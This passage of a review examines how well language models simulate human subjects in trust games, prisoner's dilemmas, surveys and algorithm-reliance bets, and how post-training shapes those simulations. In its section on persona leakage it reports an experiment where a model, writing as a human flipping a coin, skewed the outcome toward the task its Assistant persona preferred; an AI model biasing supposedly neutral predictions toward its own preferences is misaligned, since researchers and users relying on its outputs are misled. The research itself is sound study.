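| Smaller, mid-2024 | 78% | 31% |
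| Larger, mid-2024 | 97% | 68% |
| Smaller, January 2026 | 98% | 93% |
| Larger, January 2026 | over 99% | 96% |

A smaller model from 2024 bet on the algorithm about two-thirds of the time even when it saw that a human expert had the better record. By 2026, models rarely made this mistake, and the remaining preference for the algorithm was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06).

These percentages may exaggerate how far the bias has declined. In 2024, a smaller model's odds of a correct bet were nearly eight times as high when the algorithm was the stronger predictor as when it was the weaker one. In 2026, they were still about four times as high, although this estimate is uncertain. The newer models read the records so well that a ceiling effect may hide a remaining preference. A harder test, such as a choice between a predictor with seven correct predictions and one with six,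 would be more likely to reveal it.

The same caution applies to the finding that larger models are less biased. In 2024 the label changed the odds of a correct bet by a greater factor for larger models than for smaller ones. The larger models bet better mainly because they made better use of the records.

### Why a model's ratings and bets can disagree

On the six tasks common to both experiments, all eight models from 2024 favoured the human more often in their ratings than in their bets. The median model was 2.6 times as likely to favour the human when rating as when betting. Six of the eight rated the human above the algorithm but bet on the algorithm.

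The rating and the bets don't necessarily conflict when the algorithm has the better record, because the rating was about algorithms in general and each bet was about one algorithm with a known record. A person can trust doctors more than software and still bet on a program that has just been right nine times out of ten. This doesn't explain why the models also bet on algorithms with the worse record.

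A rating question gives a model little information beyond the words "a cardiologist" and "an algorithm". The most probable answer is likely to resemble what people commonly write about doctors and computers, so the model can produce it without working anything out. To place a bet, the model also has to compare two columns of predictions with the outcomes, count the matches and choose the predictor with more of them. If it can't do this reliably, other features of the prompt will have more influence on its answer.

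It is unknown why those features favoured the algorithm. Bo and colleagues mention that developers may train models to work with external software tools. Their prompt could also have contributed, since its opening words, "We've built an algorithm", might suggest that the writer expects the algorithm to do well. The research literature could be another source. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies in which algorithms predicted health and behaviour about 10% more accurately than people, on average. A model trained on such studies might predict that the algorithm would win a forecasting contest and still rate doctors higher when asked about trust.

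Whatever the cause, a simulated subject's survey answer does not establish how it would play. A subject that says it distrusts bots might send a bot as much money as it sends a person, and one that claims to have no preference might send the bot less. Predictions of the bets based on the 2024 ratings would have got the direction wrong for most of the models. Researchers could not simply correct for the discrepancy, because it reversed within about 18 months. All six newer models favoured the human less often in their ratings than in their bets, although the difference was less clear for two of them. People have the same problem to some extent. Bo and colleagues cite experiments in which questionnaire answers about trust did not predict behaviour.

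The results are stronger evidence about the models themselves than about simulated people, because Bo and colleagues did not vary personas and the prompts they print give the model no human identity. A persona might have changed the results, as it did in the dictator games of Horton and colleagues. Bo and colleagues warn that newer and more capable models may be less suitable for simulating people because they lack known human biases. That concern is reasonable, but testing it would require giving GPT-5 a persona, such as a 45-year-old nurse who has never studied statistics, before asking it to bet.

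Relying on advice is also different from cooperating. The bet concerns only whether a predictor is accurate. The model's choice between the algorithm and the cardiologist does not benefit or harm the algorithm, so there is no partner to reward or exploit. In the experiments of Karpus and colleagues, Americans expected about as much cooperation from an AI as from a human and still treated it worse. Someone could similarly think an algorithm forecasts better than a person and still feel free to cheat it. Therefore, neither algorithm appreciation in a bet nor a low trust rating is evidence of whether the model would show a machine penalty in a game.

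### Judging robots and attributing minds

Surveys can also measure how people judge a machine's behaviour, which is more relevant to the moral side of the machine penalty. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, repeated three such surveys with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two Llama 2 chat models and a GPT-3 base model. They told each chat model that it was a participant in a research experiment but gave it no personal details.

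One survey asked what a robot should do after an incident such as knocking a box off a table, for example apologise, explain itself or ask for help. Another asked how desirable, intentional and surprising various actions were, including a robot nurse bringing a sick boy a big present. GPT-4's ratings closely followed the human ones, with average rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.83. (A value of 1 would mean that GPT-4 put the items in exactly the same order as people did.)

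The third survey covered actions that people judge differently depending on whether a human or a robot performs them. Wachowiak and colleagues had the models rate each version separately, subtracted one rating from the other, and compared the differences with those in people's ratings. GPT-4's differences had a correlation with people's of 0.64 for how intentional an action was, but only 0.20 for how desirable and 0.03 for how surprising. No other model had a significant correlation on any of the three. The models tended to give an action the same score whether a human or a robot performed it.

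GPT-4 could do well on the second survey and badly on the third because some actions are better than others regardless of who performs them. A model can rank the actions correctly without distinguishing between humans and robots, and this failure will hardly lower its overall correlation with human answers. A high correlation is therefore poor evidence that a simulated subject has human attitudes to machines.

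The measurement may explain some of the weakness in the third survey. A difference between two ratings contains the error in both. Wachowiak and colleagues also took only the single most probable answer to each question, as a whole number, so rounding could have hidden small differences between a human and a robot. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step lowered the average correlation by 0.24. The base model gave the same rating to every item on most of the scales, so the study can't show whether there was a distinction that later training removed.

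GPT-4 sent less money to an "LLM" than to a person in the trust game, but in this survey it mostly failed to reproduce the distinction humans make between robots and people. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, including the persona, the wording and the kind of machine. They are at least another case in which a difference in game behavior appears without a matching difference in survey answers.

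How people judge robots probably depends on what they think goes on inside a robot. A 2026 preprint, *Machine Theory of Mind and How Large Language Models Mimic Human Mind Perception*, examines how language models attribute mental capacities to different agents. It covers 185,120 judgements, 178 for each pairing of 16 agents with 65 capacities. The models' ratings were structured broadly like people's, but they separated the capacities less sharply and grouped some of them differently, including those concerned with emotion and morality.

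This could affect a simulated machine penalty. People may exploit a bot partly because they believe it can plan and make choices but cannot be hurt. A model that does not clearly separate planning from feeling would have a weaker basis for treating the bot that way, even if its individual ratings looked plausible. Safety training may also change how much mind a model attributes to machines. However, the preprint measured ratings and not play, so it did not test whether a model that rates a bot as unable to suffer also gives it less money.

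## How well simulated subjects respond to changes in their partner

If a simulated subject treats partners labeled as bots differently from partners labeled as human, that is little evidence about people unless the subject responds to its partner roughly as people do. Few studies vary the partner label and also collect human data, but other changes to the partner have known effects on people and can be used to test how realistic the simulated responses are. Replacing the partner after every round, which prevents subjects from rewarding cooperation or punishing defection later, has one of the largest effects.

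*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, October 2026) gave five small open models a version of this test. Its human data come from a 2022 experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, in which people played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with shuffled partners. This 27.6-point difference is about twice the 13-point gap that Karpus and colleagues found between cooperation with human and AI partners in the same kind of game.

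### Fixed and shuffled partners

Each player chose blue or yellow. If both chose blue, each earned 3 points, and if both chose yellow, each earned 1. If they chose differently, the player who chose yellow earned 4 and the other earned nothing. Choosing blue, the cooperative move, therefore always lowered a player's own score by one point and raised the partner's by three.

The prompt never named the game. It described the model as "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies" and instructed it to choose "ONLY to maximize your total points over all rounds". It gave no name, age or job, so the persona was much less detailed than those in the trust games of Xie and colleagues. With a fixed partner, the prompt also listed the choices and points from earlier rounds. With shuffled partners, it stated that the opponent would change and left out any history with a particular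 opponent. The opponent was apparently a second copy of the same model.

| Player | Cooperation, fixed partner | Cooperation, shuffled partners | Points, fixed | Points, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 56.1% | 28.5% | 212 | 157 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 300 | 300 |
| Falcon 7B | Over 87% | Over 87% | 293 | 285 |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% | 289 | 270 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Above the human rate | Higher than with a fixed partner | 240 | 233 |
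| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% | 177 | 248 |

When partners changed, Gemma had the largest drop of any model, at only five points, while Llama and Phi rose. The models earned more than people in nearly every case, but only because their partners were so generous. A player trying only to maximize points would have defected against every stranger, which would have earned 400 points instead of 300 against Qwen. So the models' cooperation with shuffled partners matched neither human behavior nor the prompt's instructions.

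The results are similar when cooperation is averaged over ten rounds at a time. Qwen, Falcon and Gemma stayed at or near full cooperation throughout. With a fixed partner, Llama was well above the human rate for most of the game and close to it at the end, while Phi was close only between rounds 10 and 20. With shuffled partners, Phi approached the human rate around the middle of the game and then moved away from it.

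Phi's average cooperation rate over the two conditions was misleadingly close to the human average, at 39% compared with 42%. Shuffling the partners lowered human cooperation by 28 points but raised Phi's by 22.

The study, from Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, is small and reports no significance tests. Each model seems to have played one game per condition, so chance could explain some of the change in Llama and Phi. The shuffled condition changed the partner and also removed the model's record of play, so the model couldn't learn to expect another defector after meeting several in a row, as people can.

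A further problem is that blue was always the cooperative choice, and the prompt listed it first. Language models sometimes favour an option because of its letter or position, so Qwen's 200 blue answers could reflect perfect cooperation or a bias toward answering "B". Only running a version with the colours swapped would distinguish the two.

### The ceiling effect

If Qwen also chose blue every time with both a "human" and a "bot", the ceiling effect would make the result uninformative, since Qwen ignored even a change that halves cooperation among people.

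The problem begins well short of 100%. Among the American participants of Karpus and colleagues, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 49% with a human to 36% with an AI. In terms of odds (the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting), it fell from 0.96 to 0.56, or by about 41%. If the label reduced a model's odds by the same proportion, the visible gap would depend heavily on where the model started:

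| Cooperation with "a human" | Cooperation with "an AI" | Label gap |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 36% | 13 points |
| 93% | 89% | 4 points |
| 99% | 98.3% | 0.7 points |

A researcher would need about 220 decisions under each label for an 80% chance of detecting the first gap, and more than 4,000 for the last. Running thousands of simulated games is cheap, but most studies in this field have not done it. If the rate is exactly 100% under both labels, no number of games would reveal a difference.

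A label need not affect the odds in this way. It could lower a model's cooperation from 100% to 60%, and that gap would be good evidence of a penalty. The ceiling only makes a zero gap hard to interpret. A zero gap deserves attention if the same model, in the same game, cooperates less for some other reason that would also affect people.

The same arithmetic applies to human data. Dvorak and colleagues found drops of seven points in the prisoner's dilemma and six in the stag hunt, which are nearly identical as changes in odds. The slightly smaller drop in the stag hunt may therefore be due more to its higher starting point than to people's attitude to the machine.

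### Whether models generally cooperate too much

Excessive cooperation appears to extend beyond small models like Gao and Raffo's, which have roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters each, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026. Teo's May 2026 review, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, tabulates fifteen studies of language models in strategic games. In most of them, the models were fairer or more cooperative than people, or closer to the choices that game theory prescribes. For example, they split money more evenly in dictator games and cooperated more in prisoner's dilemmas. Coordination games were an exception, as GPT-4 did worse than people in one where the players had to settle on one of two outcomes.

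Not all fifteen are real comparisons between models and people. Two of the studies had no human players, and a third, Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment, measured only how people play against models. Several others took their human results from older experiments with different participants.

The sizes of these differences are even less certain. Teo worked largely from abstracts and found only one firm pair of numbers for cooperation. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. That is a large difference, but 65% is well below 100%, so the model could easily show a penalty. The direction of the difference also varies by model. In a study of 100-round games, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than the typical person, and Llama 3 cooperated less.

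Teo also offers an explanation. Behavioural economists often describe a human choice as the solution from game theory plus a correction for the ways people depart from it:

human choice = game-theoretic solution + *δ*

The correction, *δ*, covers things like a dislike of unfair offers, and Teo attributes it to limits on how much people can compute. A language model has been trained on textbook solutions to the standard games and can repeat them without working them out, so its *δ* in these games should be close to zero.

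If Teo's account were right, simulated subjects would show no machine penalty in any textbook game. The solution to a prisoner's dilemma is the same whether the partner is a person or a program, so the penalty would be part of the human correction that models lack. But the account fits the evidence on cooperation badly. The solution to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect, and GPT-3.5 defected less often than people did. GPT-4 sent almost $7 in the trust game of Xie and colleagues, where the textbook answer is to send nothing. The account works better for games of reasoning, such as guessing two thirds of the average, in which models choose closer to the theoretical answer than people do. Post-training may better explain the models' generosity, since base models in some cases predict human behavior more accurately.

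### How far a persona moves play

Giving a model a persona might bring its responses down from the ceiling. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 personas on four open models: Ministral 3 3B, Phi-4 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E4B. In each of 15 rounds, the simulated subject and its partner exchanged a message in Portuguese and then chose to split or steal. If both split, each earned 3 points. If both stole, each earned 1. If only one stole, that player earned 5. The partner was GPT-4.1 mini, with a short prompt that gave it no strategy.

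The personas had strong personalities. Pedro, a 28-year-old car salesman, cares only about his own gain. Hugo retaliates when betrayed, and Tomás believes people are nice only when they want something. Others were trusting, loyal or anxious. Half of the 20 were self-interested, suspicious or emotionally volatile.

Even so, both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Ministral and Phi-4 split in every round of most games. The two Gemma models varied more, sometimes copying the partner's last move and sometimes refusing to cooperate again after a betrayal. Trusting and dutiful personas cooperated most. Personas in the "analytical" group were the most likely to exploit the partner, but that group had only two members, one of them a risk-taker.

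These results suggest that an ordinary persona only weakly steers such models. If a description of a selfish salesman often fails to produce selfish play, the single word "bot" is unlikely to change the same model's play much, even if the model has learned that people treat bots worse. Larger models may be easier to steer, since those Horton and colleagues tested mostly acted on the one-line motives they were given.

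However, the comparison is hard to interpret because the partner, GPT-4.1 mini, was itself cooperative, and steady cooperation can be a sensible reply to a partner who keeps splitting. Ministral also tended to announce its decision at the end of its message, which let the partner respond to it. Leon and colleagues had no human players, so there is no human rate to compare with the 74%. They plan to have people play the same game with the partner in virtual reality.

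### Averages that agree and people who do not

A model could match the average gap between how people treat humans and bots but attribute that gap to the wrong participants. In a hypothetical trust game, half of the participants trust AI and half distrust it. The table shows the amounts they send to a human and to a bot in reality and in two simulations.

| | Those who trust AI: human, bot | Those who distrust AI: human, bot | Everyone: human, bot |
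|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | $6.00, $6.00 | $5.00, $3.00 | $5.50, $4.50 |
| Flat simulation | $5.50, $4.50 | $5.50, $4.50 | $5.50, $4.50 |
| Exaggerated simulation | $7.00, $8.00 | $4.00, $1.00 | $5.50, $4.50 |

Real people, the flat simulation and the exaggerated simulation all have an average gap of $1. Among real people, those who trust AI have no gap and the others have a gap of $2. The flat simulation gives everyone the same gap, while the exaggerated one makes the people who trust AI prefer bots. The averages no longer match if the population changes so that 80% trust AI. The real gap would then be $0.40, but the flat simulation would still predict $1, and the exaggerated one would predict that people favour the bot by $0.20.

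Both kinds of error occur in practice. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports a test by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The researchers created a "digital twin" of each respondent in three surveys from January to April 2026, which had between about 3,400 and 6,700 respondents each (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). Each twin's prompt contained the person's demographic details, voting history, 71 answers from an earlier survey, and a model's notes on what sort of person they were. These personas are much more detailed than any in the economic games, and one of the 71 answers even covered whether more AI in daily life is good for society.

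The twins' answers varied less than real people's. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) gives the example of a question about trouble falling asleep. Among real adults, 36% had trouble on some days, 20% on most days or every day, and 10% never. Among the twins, 77% had trouble on some days, 1% more often than that, and none never. If "never" counts as 0 and "every day" as 4, the averages are almost the same, at 1.7 for people and 1.8 for twins, but the standard deviation is 1.0 for people and only 0.4 for twins. In 47% of the questions, there was at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened with the human respondents.

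The differences between groups were too large among the twins. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that 72% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats, including people who lean towards each party, approved of President Trump's performance in January. Among the twins, the figures were 88% and 7%, a gap of 81 points instead of 66. Overall approval among real adults then fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, while approval among the twins stayed at 46%. This lack of change is a little like ignoring the shuffled partners, although much of what moved public opinion may have happened after the model's training data ended.

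In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured the exaggeration in two Claude and two Llama models, using two other surveys. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but as much as 67% in the simulations. On questions about values from 63 countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate about individuals than a simple statistical baseline built from their demographic details. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest.

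A simulation can get the answers to every question in the right proportions and still fail to resemble people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each respondent as a list of 100 answers. For each human, they found the most similar simulated respondent and measured how much the two lists differed. They took the value that 95% of these distances fall below and divided it by the same value for distances between humans:

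coverage gap = distance from humans to nearest simulated respondent ÷ distance from humans to nearest other human

A second sample of real people scores 1, and higher scores mean the simulation has left some people without a counterpart. Six models, including small versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on a survey of values and between 1.28 and 1.37 on an election survey. Kumagae and Kaneko compared them with artificial respondents whose answer to each question was drawn independently from the real proportions, so one might attend church weekly and also say that religion is unimportant. These incoherent respondents scored 1.16 on the values survey and 1.25 on the election survey, better than every model.

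The comparison somewhat favours the artificial respondents, because Kumagae and Kaneko built them from the same human data used to score them. Correcting the models' proportions on every question reduced their scores on the first survey to between 1.13 and 1.15, so even perfect averages would not have produced the right mixture of people. The full-size GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly did better than the small versions, but neither matched a statistical model that also accounted for how pairs of answers were related.

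These are surveys, and nobody has made the same comparison for a label gap. They suggest that a simulated average penalty against bots would be more believable than a simulated finding that a particular group, such as young people or Republicans, treats bots worse.

### Where simulations match people

Language models have also reproduced human behavior in some economic experiments. One study in Teo's review compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with data from 88,595 people and found that, on average, the models' behavior in bargaining and trust games was statistically indistinguishable from that of a randomly chosen human. Others, including one by Aher and colleagues, reproduced the human pattern in the ultimatum game. In simulated auctions, GPT-4 showed the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who has overestimated the prize's value.

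Pew's twins also did well on some questions, coming within three points of the real Democrats on presidential approval. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists about two dozen questions from the January survey on which GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 or both came within five points of the human answers on average. These include whether people have a retirement account and whether they expect 2026 to be better than 2025. The two models often succeeded on different questions, which makes it hard to know in advance which answers to believe.

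The best evidence for simulation comes from a test in which the model could not have seen the answers. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used a 2025 survey to build 1,271 simulated residents of the Baltimore area and had GPT-4.1 answer 22 questions planned for 2026. They registered the predictions in July 2026, before any resident had answered. The model put the questions in roughly the right order by average answer, with a rank correlation of 0.71. It predicted which questions would divide city residents from county residents even better (0.88), almost as well as one half of the human sample could predict the other.

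Its failures were much like those in the other studies. The simulated residents agreed with each other too much, and the spread of their answers differed significantly from the human spread on 20 of the 22 questions. The predicted differences between liberals and conservatives had a correlation of only 0.08 with the real ones, and were in the right direction about half the time. Real liberals and conservatives differed little on these questions, which were mostly about local life. The model was generally better at predicting the direction of a difference between two groups than its size.

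A label gap is also a difference between two averages, so the finding by Bafna and colleagues is some reason to trust its sign more than its size. But they compared kinds of people, whereas a label gap compares how the same kind of person treats two partners. A 2026 study in *Nature* by Ashokkumar and colleagues, which Bafna and colleagues cite, provides closer evidence. In that study, language models predicted the direction and relative size of effects in survey experiments but consistently overestimated them. If the same held for partner labels, a simulated machine penalty of 20 points would suggest that people also penalize machines, but by less than 20 points.

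## What pretraining and post-training each contribute

A simulated machine penalty is evidence about people only if the model learned it from people. The model could instead have learned it from the training that made it an assistant, in which case the penalty would reflect a developer's decisions about how a chatbot should talk. There are three plausible accounts of how pretraining and post-training shape a simulated human's treatment of a bot.

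On the inheritance account, the model learns from human writing that people treat bots worse than they treat other people, and it retains this knowledge through post-training. A persona prompt elicits this knowledge, so the base model and the post-trained model should show about the same gap in treatment.

According to the flattening account, the base model treats human and bot partners differently, and post-training shrinks this gap because raters reward fairness and generosity. The simulated subject becomes kinder to everyone, which leaves little room for a difference between partners.

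On the leakage account, post-training gives the assistant opinions about AI that leak into characters who would not hold them. The direction of the effect depends on the opinion. An assistant that has learned to deny that machines have feelings might play a human who sees no point in giving money to a machine, while one that has learned to speak well of AI might play a human who is unusually kind to bots.

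The table uses invented amounts to show what each account would predict in a trust game. The base model always sends $5.50 to a human and $4.30 to a bot, a gap of $1.20.

| Account | Post-trained model sends a human | Post-trained model sends a bot | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | $5.50 | $4.30 | $1.20 |
| Flattening | $8.00 | $7.70 | $0.30 |
| Leakage, dismissive of AI | $5.50 | $3.00 | $2.50 |
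| Leakage, favourable to AI | $5.50 | $5.20 | $0.30 |

Flattening and a favourable opinion of AI can produce the same gap, so its size alone would not distinguish them. The amount sent to a human would help, since only flattening raises it here. The accounts can also be true together. For example, a dismissive opinion of AI could widen the gap while general generosity narrowed it, and the net gap might again be $1.20.

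The trust games of Xie and colleagues are compatible with any of these explanations. GPT-4 sent $1.50 less to an "LLM" than to a person, while GPT-3.5 Turbo sent slightly more to the "LLM", although OpenAI made both models and presumably pretrained them on much the same kind of text. Post-training could explain the difference, but so could GPT-4's greater ability to learn from its training data.

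### One character among many

In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's research blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a base model to an author who has to understand every character in a story. In one example, written with the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Linda asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Predicting text like this requires some representation of what each of them wants. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, which answers users' questions. Marks and colleagues do not claim the idea as their own and are unsure how much of a model's behaviour it explains.

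If they are right, a post-trained model can still simulate a suspicious or selfish human when given a persona prompt. That would favour inheritance, as does their evidence that post-training mostly reuses what the model already had. In one study they cite, fewer than 1% of the features that researchers identified inside a post-trained model were specific to it.

However, the Assistant's preferences sometimes appear in other characters' words. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a human flips a coin to decide which task to offer the Assistant. Heads means working out a probability with dice, and tails means writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue writing as the human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. It generally favoured the more agreeable task across 50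 versions of the message, which used different pairs of tasks and swapped which side of the coin went with which task. Its base model mostly gave probabilities close to 50%.

One proposed explanation for the coin-flip result is "persona leakage", in which post-training makes the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes, perhaps including every character. Another is that the model has learned to predict situations that turn out the way the Assistant would like. Either could affect a simulated subject. But the coin flip decides what the Assistant will have to do next, and one of the tasks is monstrous. Nothing similar is at stake for the Assistant when a persona divides $10 with a bot, so the experiment is better evidence that the Assistant's preferences can leak than that its opinion about bots would leak into a simulated subject.

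The leak is also inconsistent. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem.

Most simulations of human subjects use the conversation format, so the subject's decision appears in the Assistant's reply. A post-trained model may therefore be writing an Assistant who plays Emily Johnson, the software engineer in the trust games, instead of writing Emily Johnson directly. The Assistant could play her faithfully or distort her behavior, and we can't tell which from the final decision.

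#### How firmly the Assistant is in place

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried to locate the Assistant among a model's other characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. They also recorded the activations when the models answered as themselves. The main difference between roles ran from fantastical characters at one end to Assistant-like ones at the other. They defined the Assistant axis as:

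Assistant axis = average activations as the default Assistant − average activations across the roles

They then steered the models along this axis while asking them questions such as "Who are you?" When they told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Tongyi Lab had developed it in China. After they steered it slightly away from the Assistant, it replied that it was born in São Paulo. When they told it to be a debugger, it gave its name as Qwen, but after steering it gave its name as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience.

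These examples exaggerate the problem for simulations, because Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles in which the models tended to keep their identity as an AI. Their prompts also assigned only an occupation, and the full biographies in the trust games probably have a stronger effect. But many of the trust-game personas had professional jobs, and "engineer" and "analyst" were among the five most Assistant-like roles in Gemma. If a simulated engineer still partly identified as an AI, a bot would be one of its own kind, and the label gap would no longer measure how a human treats a machine.

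Lu and colleagues also steered two base models towards the Assistant and had them complete sentences beginning with phrases like "My job is to". The completions more often described supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and more often mentioned traits like kindness or friendliness. The Assistant therefore seems to have developed from helpful human characters that existed before post-training, and to have become associated with AI later. This makes it hard to separate the contributions of pretraining and post-training, because a simulated subject's courtesy to bots might come from the Assistant, whose own courtesy might come from human writing about therapists.

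The paper concludes that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. This helps the inheritance account, because a good persona prompt may be enough to move a model away from the Assistant. But the axis measures how Assistant-like a character is, and no one has shown that it also tracks how that character treats machines.

### Predicting people before and after post-training

According to *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), post-training makes models better at predicting people's decisions in some kinds of games and worse in others. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. They tested how well the models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had already made in multi-round games, rather than having the models play.

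In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In the negotiation game, they haggle over a price. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides 20 times whether to believe a seller's claims about a product. The remaining decisions came from ten-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, where both players gain by making the same choice but disagree about which choice is better.

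For each decision, the prompt contained the rules, the person's role and everything that had happened so far, and stopped where the decision would appear. Shapira and colleagues then read the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible next words. In bargaining, they calculated:

predicted chance of accepting = *p*(accept) ÷ [*p*(accept) + *p*(reject)]

If a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.60, "reject" 0.30 and all other words 0.10, the predicted chance of accepting is 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or 67%. The method needs no random sampling and works on both kinds of model. It is unreliable when most of the probability goes to irrelevant words, so the researchers dropped any pair in which either model gave the valid answers less than 80% of the probability on average. They also dropped pairs in which both models predicted people poorly.

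The better model in each remaining pair was the one whose predictions correlated more closely with the human decisions. The table counts these wins.

| Human decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Ten-round matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| All multi-round games | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
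| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models won the comparisons in multi-round games by nearly ten to one. The post-trained models won by about four to one in one-shot games, drawn from a separate collection of 2,416 games and about 93,000 human decisions. They won in all 12 types of one-shot game, including the prisoner's dilemma (57 to 14) and the stag hunt (60 to 11). The model pairs are not fully independent, since many share a developer and a few share a model, but the base models' advantage in multi-round games appeared in all 23 model families.

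A similar pattern appeared within the longer games. In the first round, before the players had any history, the post-trained models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though only the bargaining result is clearly beyond chance. From the second round on, the base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

Differences in prompt format could not explain the overall result. The base models still won by about five to one whether both models in a pair received plain text or the conversation format that only the post-trained models had been trained on.

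Giving the models personas did not close the gap between the post-trained and base models either. Shapira and colleagues told the models to be one of five kinds of player: someone with no experience, an expert in behavioural economics, someone who values fairness, someone out for personal gain, or someone who goes by gut feeling. In bargaining and negotiation, the base models won between 94% and 96% of comparisons with every persona. Even with the "selfish" instruction, which should counteract trained generosity, they won 100 comparisons to 6. However, these personas were brief instructions about motive and experience rather than whole human identities.

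#### What post-training may do to a gap

Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training teaches a model what people approve of, which differs from what they do once they have been cheated or have a reputation to protect. They cite a theoretical result that describes the ideal outcome of a common form of reinforcement learning:

new probability ∝ old probability × *e*^(*reward*/*β*)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and *β* controls how close the trained model must stay to the original. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and the rest less likely.

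Post-training that rewards sharing could shrink a machine penalty through a ceiling effect, without changing the attitude toward bots that the model inherited from pretraining. Suppose a base model shares with a human 60% of the time and with a bot 40% of the time, and post-training multiplies the odds of sharing by ten for both partners. The rates rise to 94% and 87%, so the gap falls from 20 points to 7, even though nothing in the training concerned bots. If post-training multiplied the odds by a different amount for bots than for humans, the attitude itself would have changed.

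Some evidence points to amplification rather than flattening. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) cites a study in which reinforcement learning from human feedback amplified cognitive biases. One of these, omission bias, is the tendency to judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful inaction, and it reached 45 percentage points in the models, compared with 5 in people. A machine penalty could grow in the same way if raters preferred answers that put humans first.

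It is also unclear how much of the models' generosity comes from post-training. In *M-CARE* (2026), Mistral 7B cooperated in every round of its games and Llama 3.1 8B in 71%, so a generous default is common but not universal. The paper notes that comparing base and post-trained versions of the same model would isolate the contribution of human feedback.

#### Which version to use as a stand-in

If the findings of Shapira and colleagues extend to the machine penalty, a post-trained model would be better for simulating the one-shot games of Karpus and colleagues or Dvorak and colleagues. For the 20-round public goods game of Makovi and colleagues or the repeated prisoner's dilemmas in *Playing Against the Machine*, a base model would be better, except perhaps in the first round.

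There is good reason to doubt that the findings extend that far, especially for one-shot games. Shapira and colleagues found that people's choices in those games correlate with the game theory solutions (0.62), and that post-trained models' predictions are closer to those solutions than base models' are (0.41 against 0.28). This may be why post-trained models predict people's choices better in these games. But the solutions don't depend on whether the partner is labeled a human or a bot, so this kind of accuracy doesn't help predict how people's choices differ between the two labels.

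Correlation is also a limited measure, because it does not change if every prediction is 30 points too high. A model can track changes in human cooperation and still predict cooperation at the ceiling. The base models' advantage was also much smaller in the repeated matrix games, where the typical difference in correlation was 0.04 to 0.11 depending on model size, than in bargaining, where it was 0.22 to 0.36. Most of the repeated penalty experiments look more like the matrix games than like bargaining.

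Most importantly, the study did not vary the partner label. Everyone in the multi-round games played against a language model or a strategy derived from one. In bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, the interface gave the opponent a name such as Alice and did not disclose that it was a model. In the repeated matrix games, the researchers told participants that they might face a human or an artificial agent. No one knew for certain that they were playing a machine. The base models may therefore be better at predicting how people act when they think they are probably playing a person, but not how their behavior would change if they knew they were playing a machine.

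Other work makes a broader case for base models. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) cites four earlier studies in which carefully prompted base models simulated people better than post-trained ones. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports this loss of human likeness across model families and with every kind of post-training it examined. Base models have become more human-like with each generation, while the gap between them and their post-trained versions has widened. Personas based on information about individual participants didn't improve predictions of what those participants would do.

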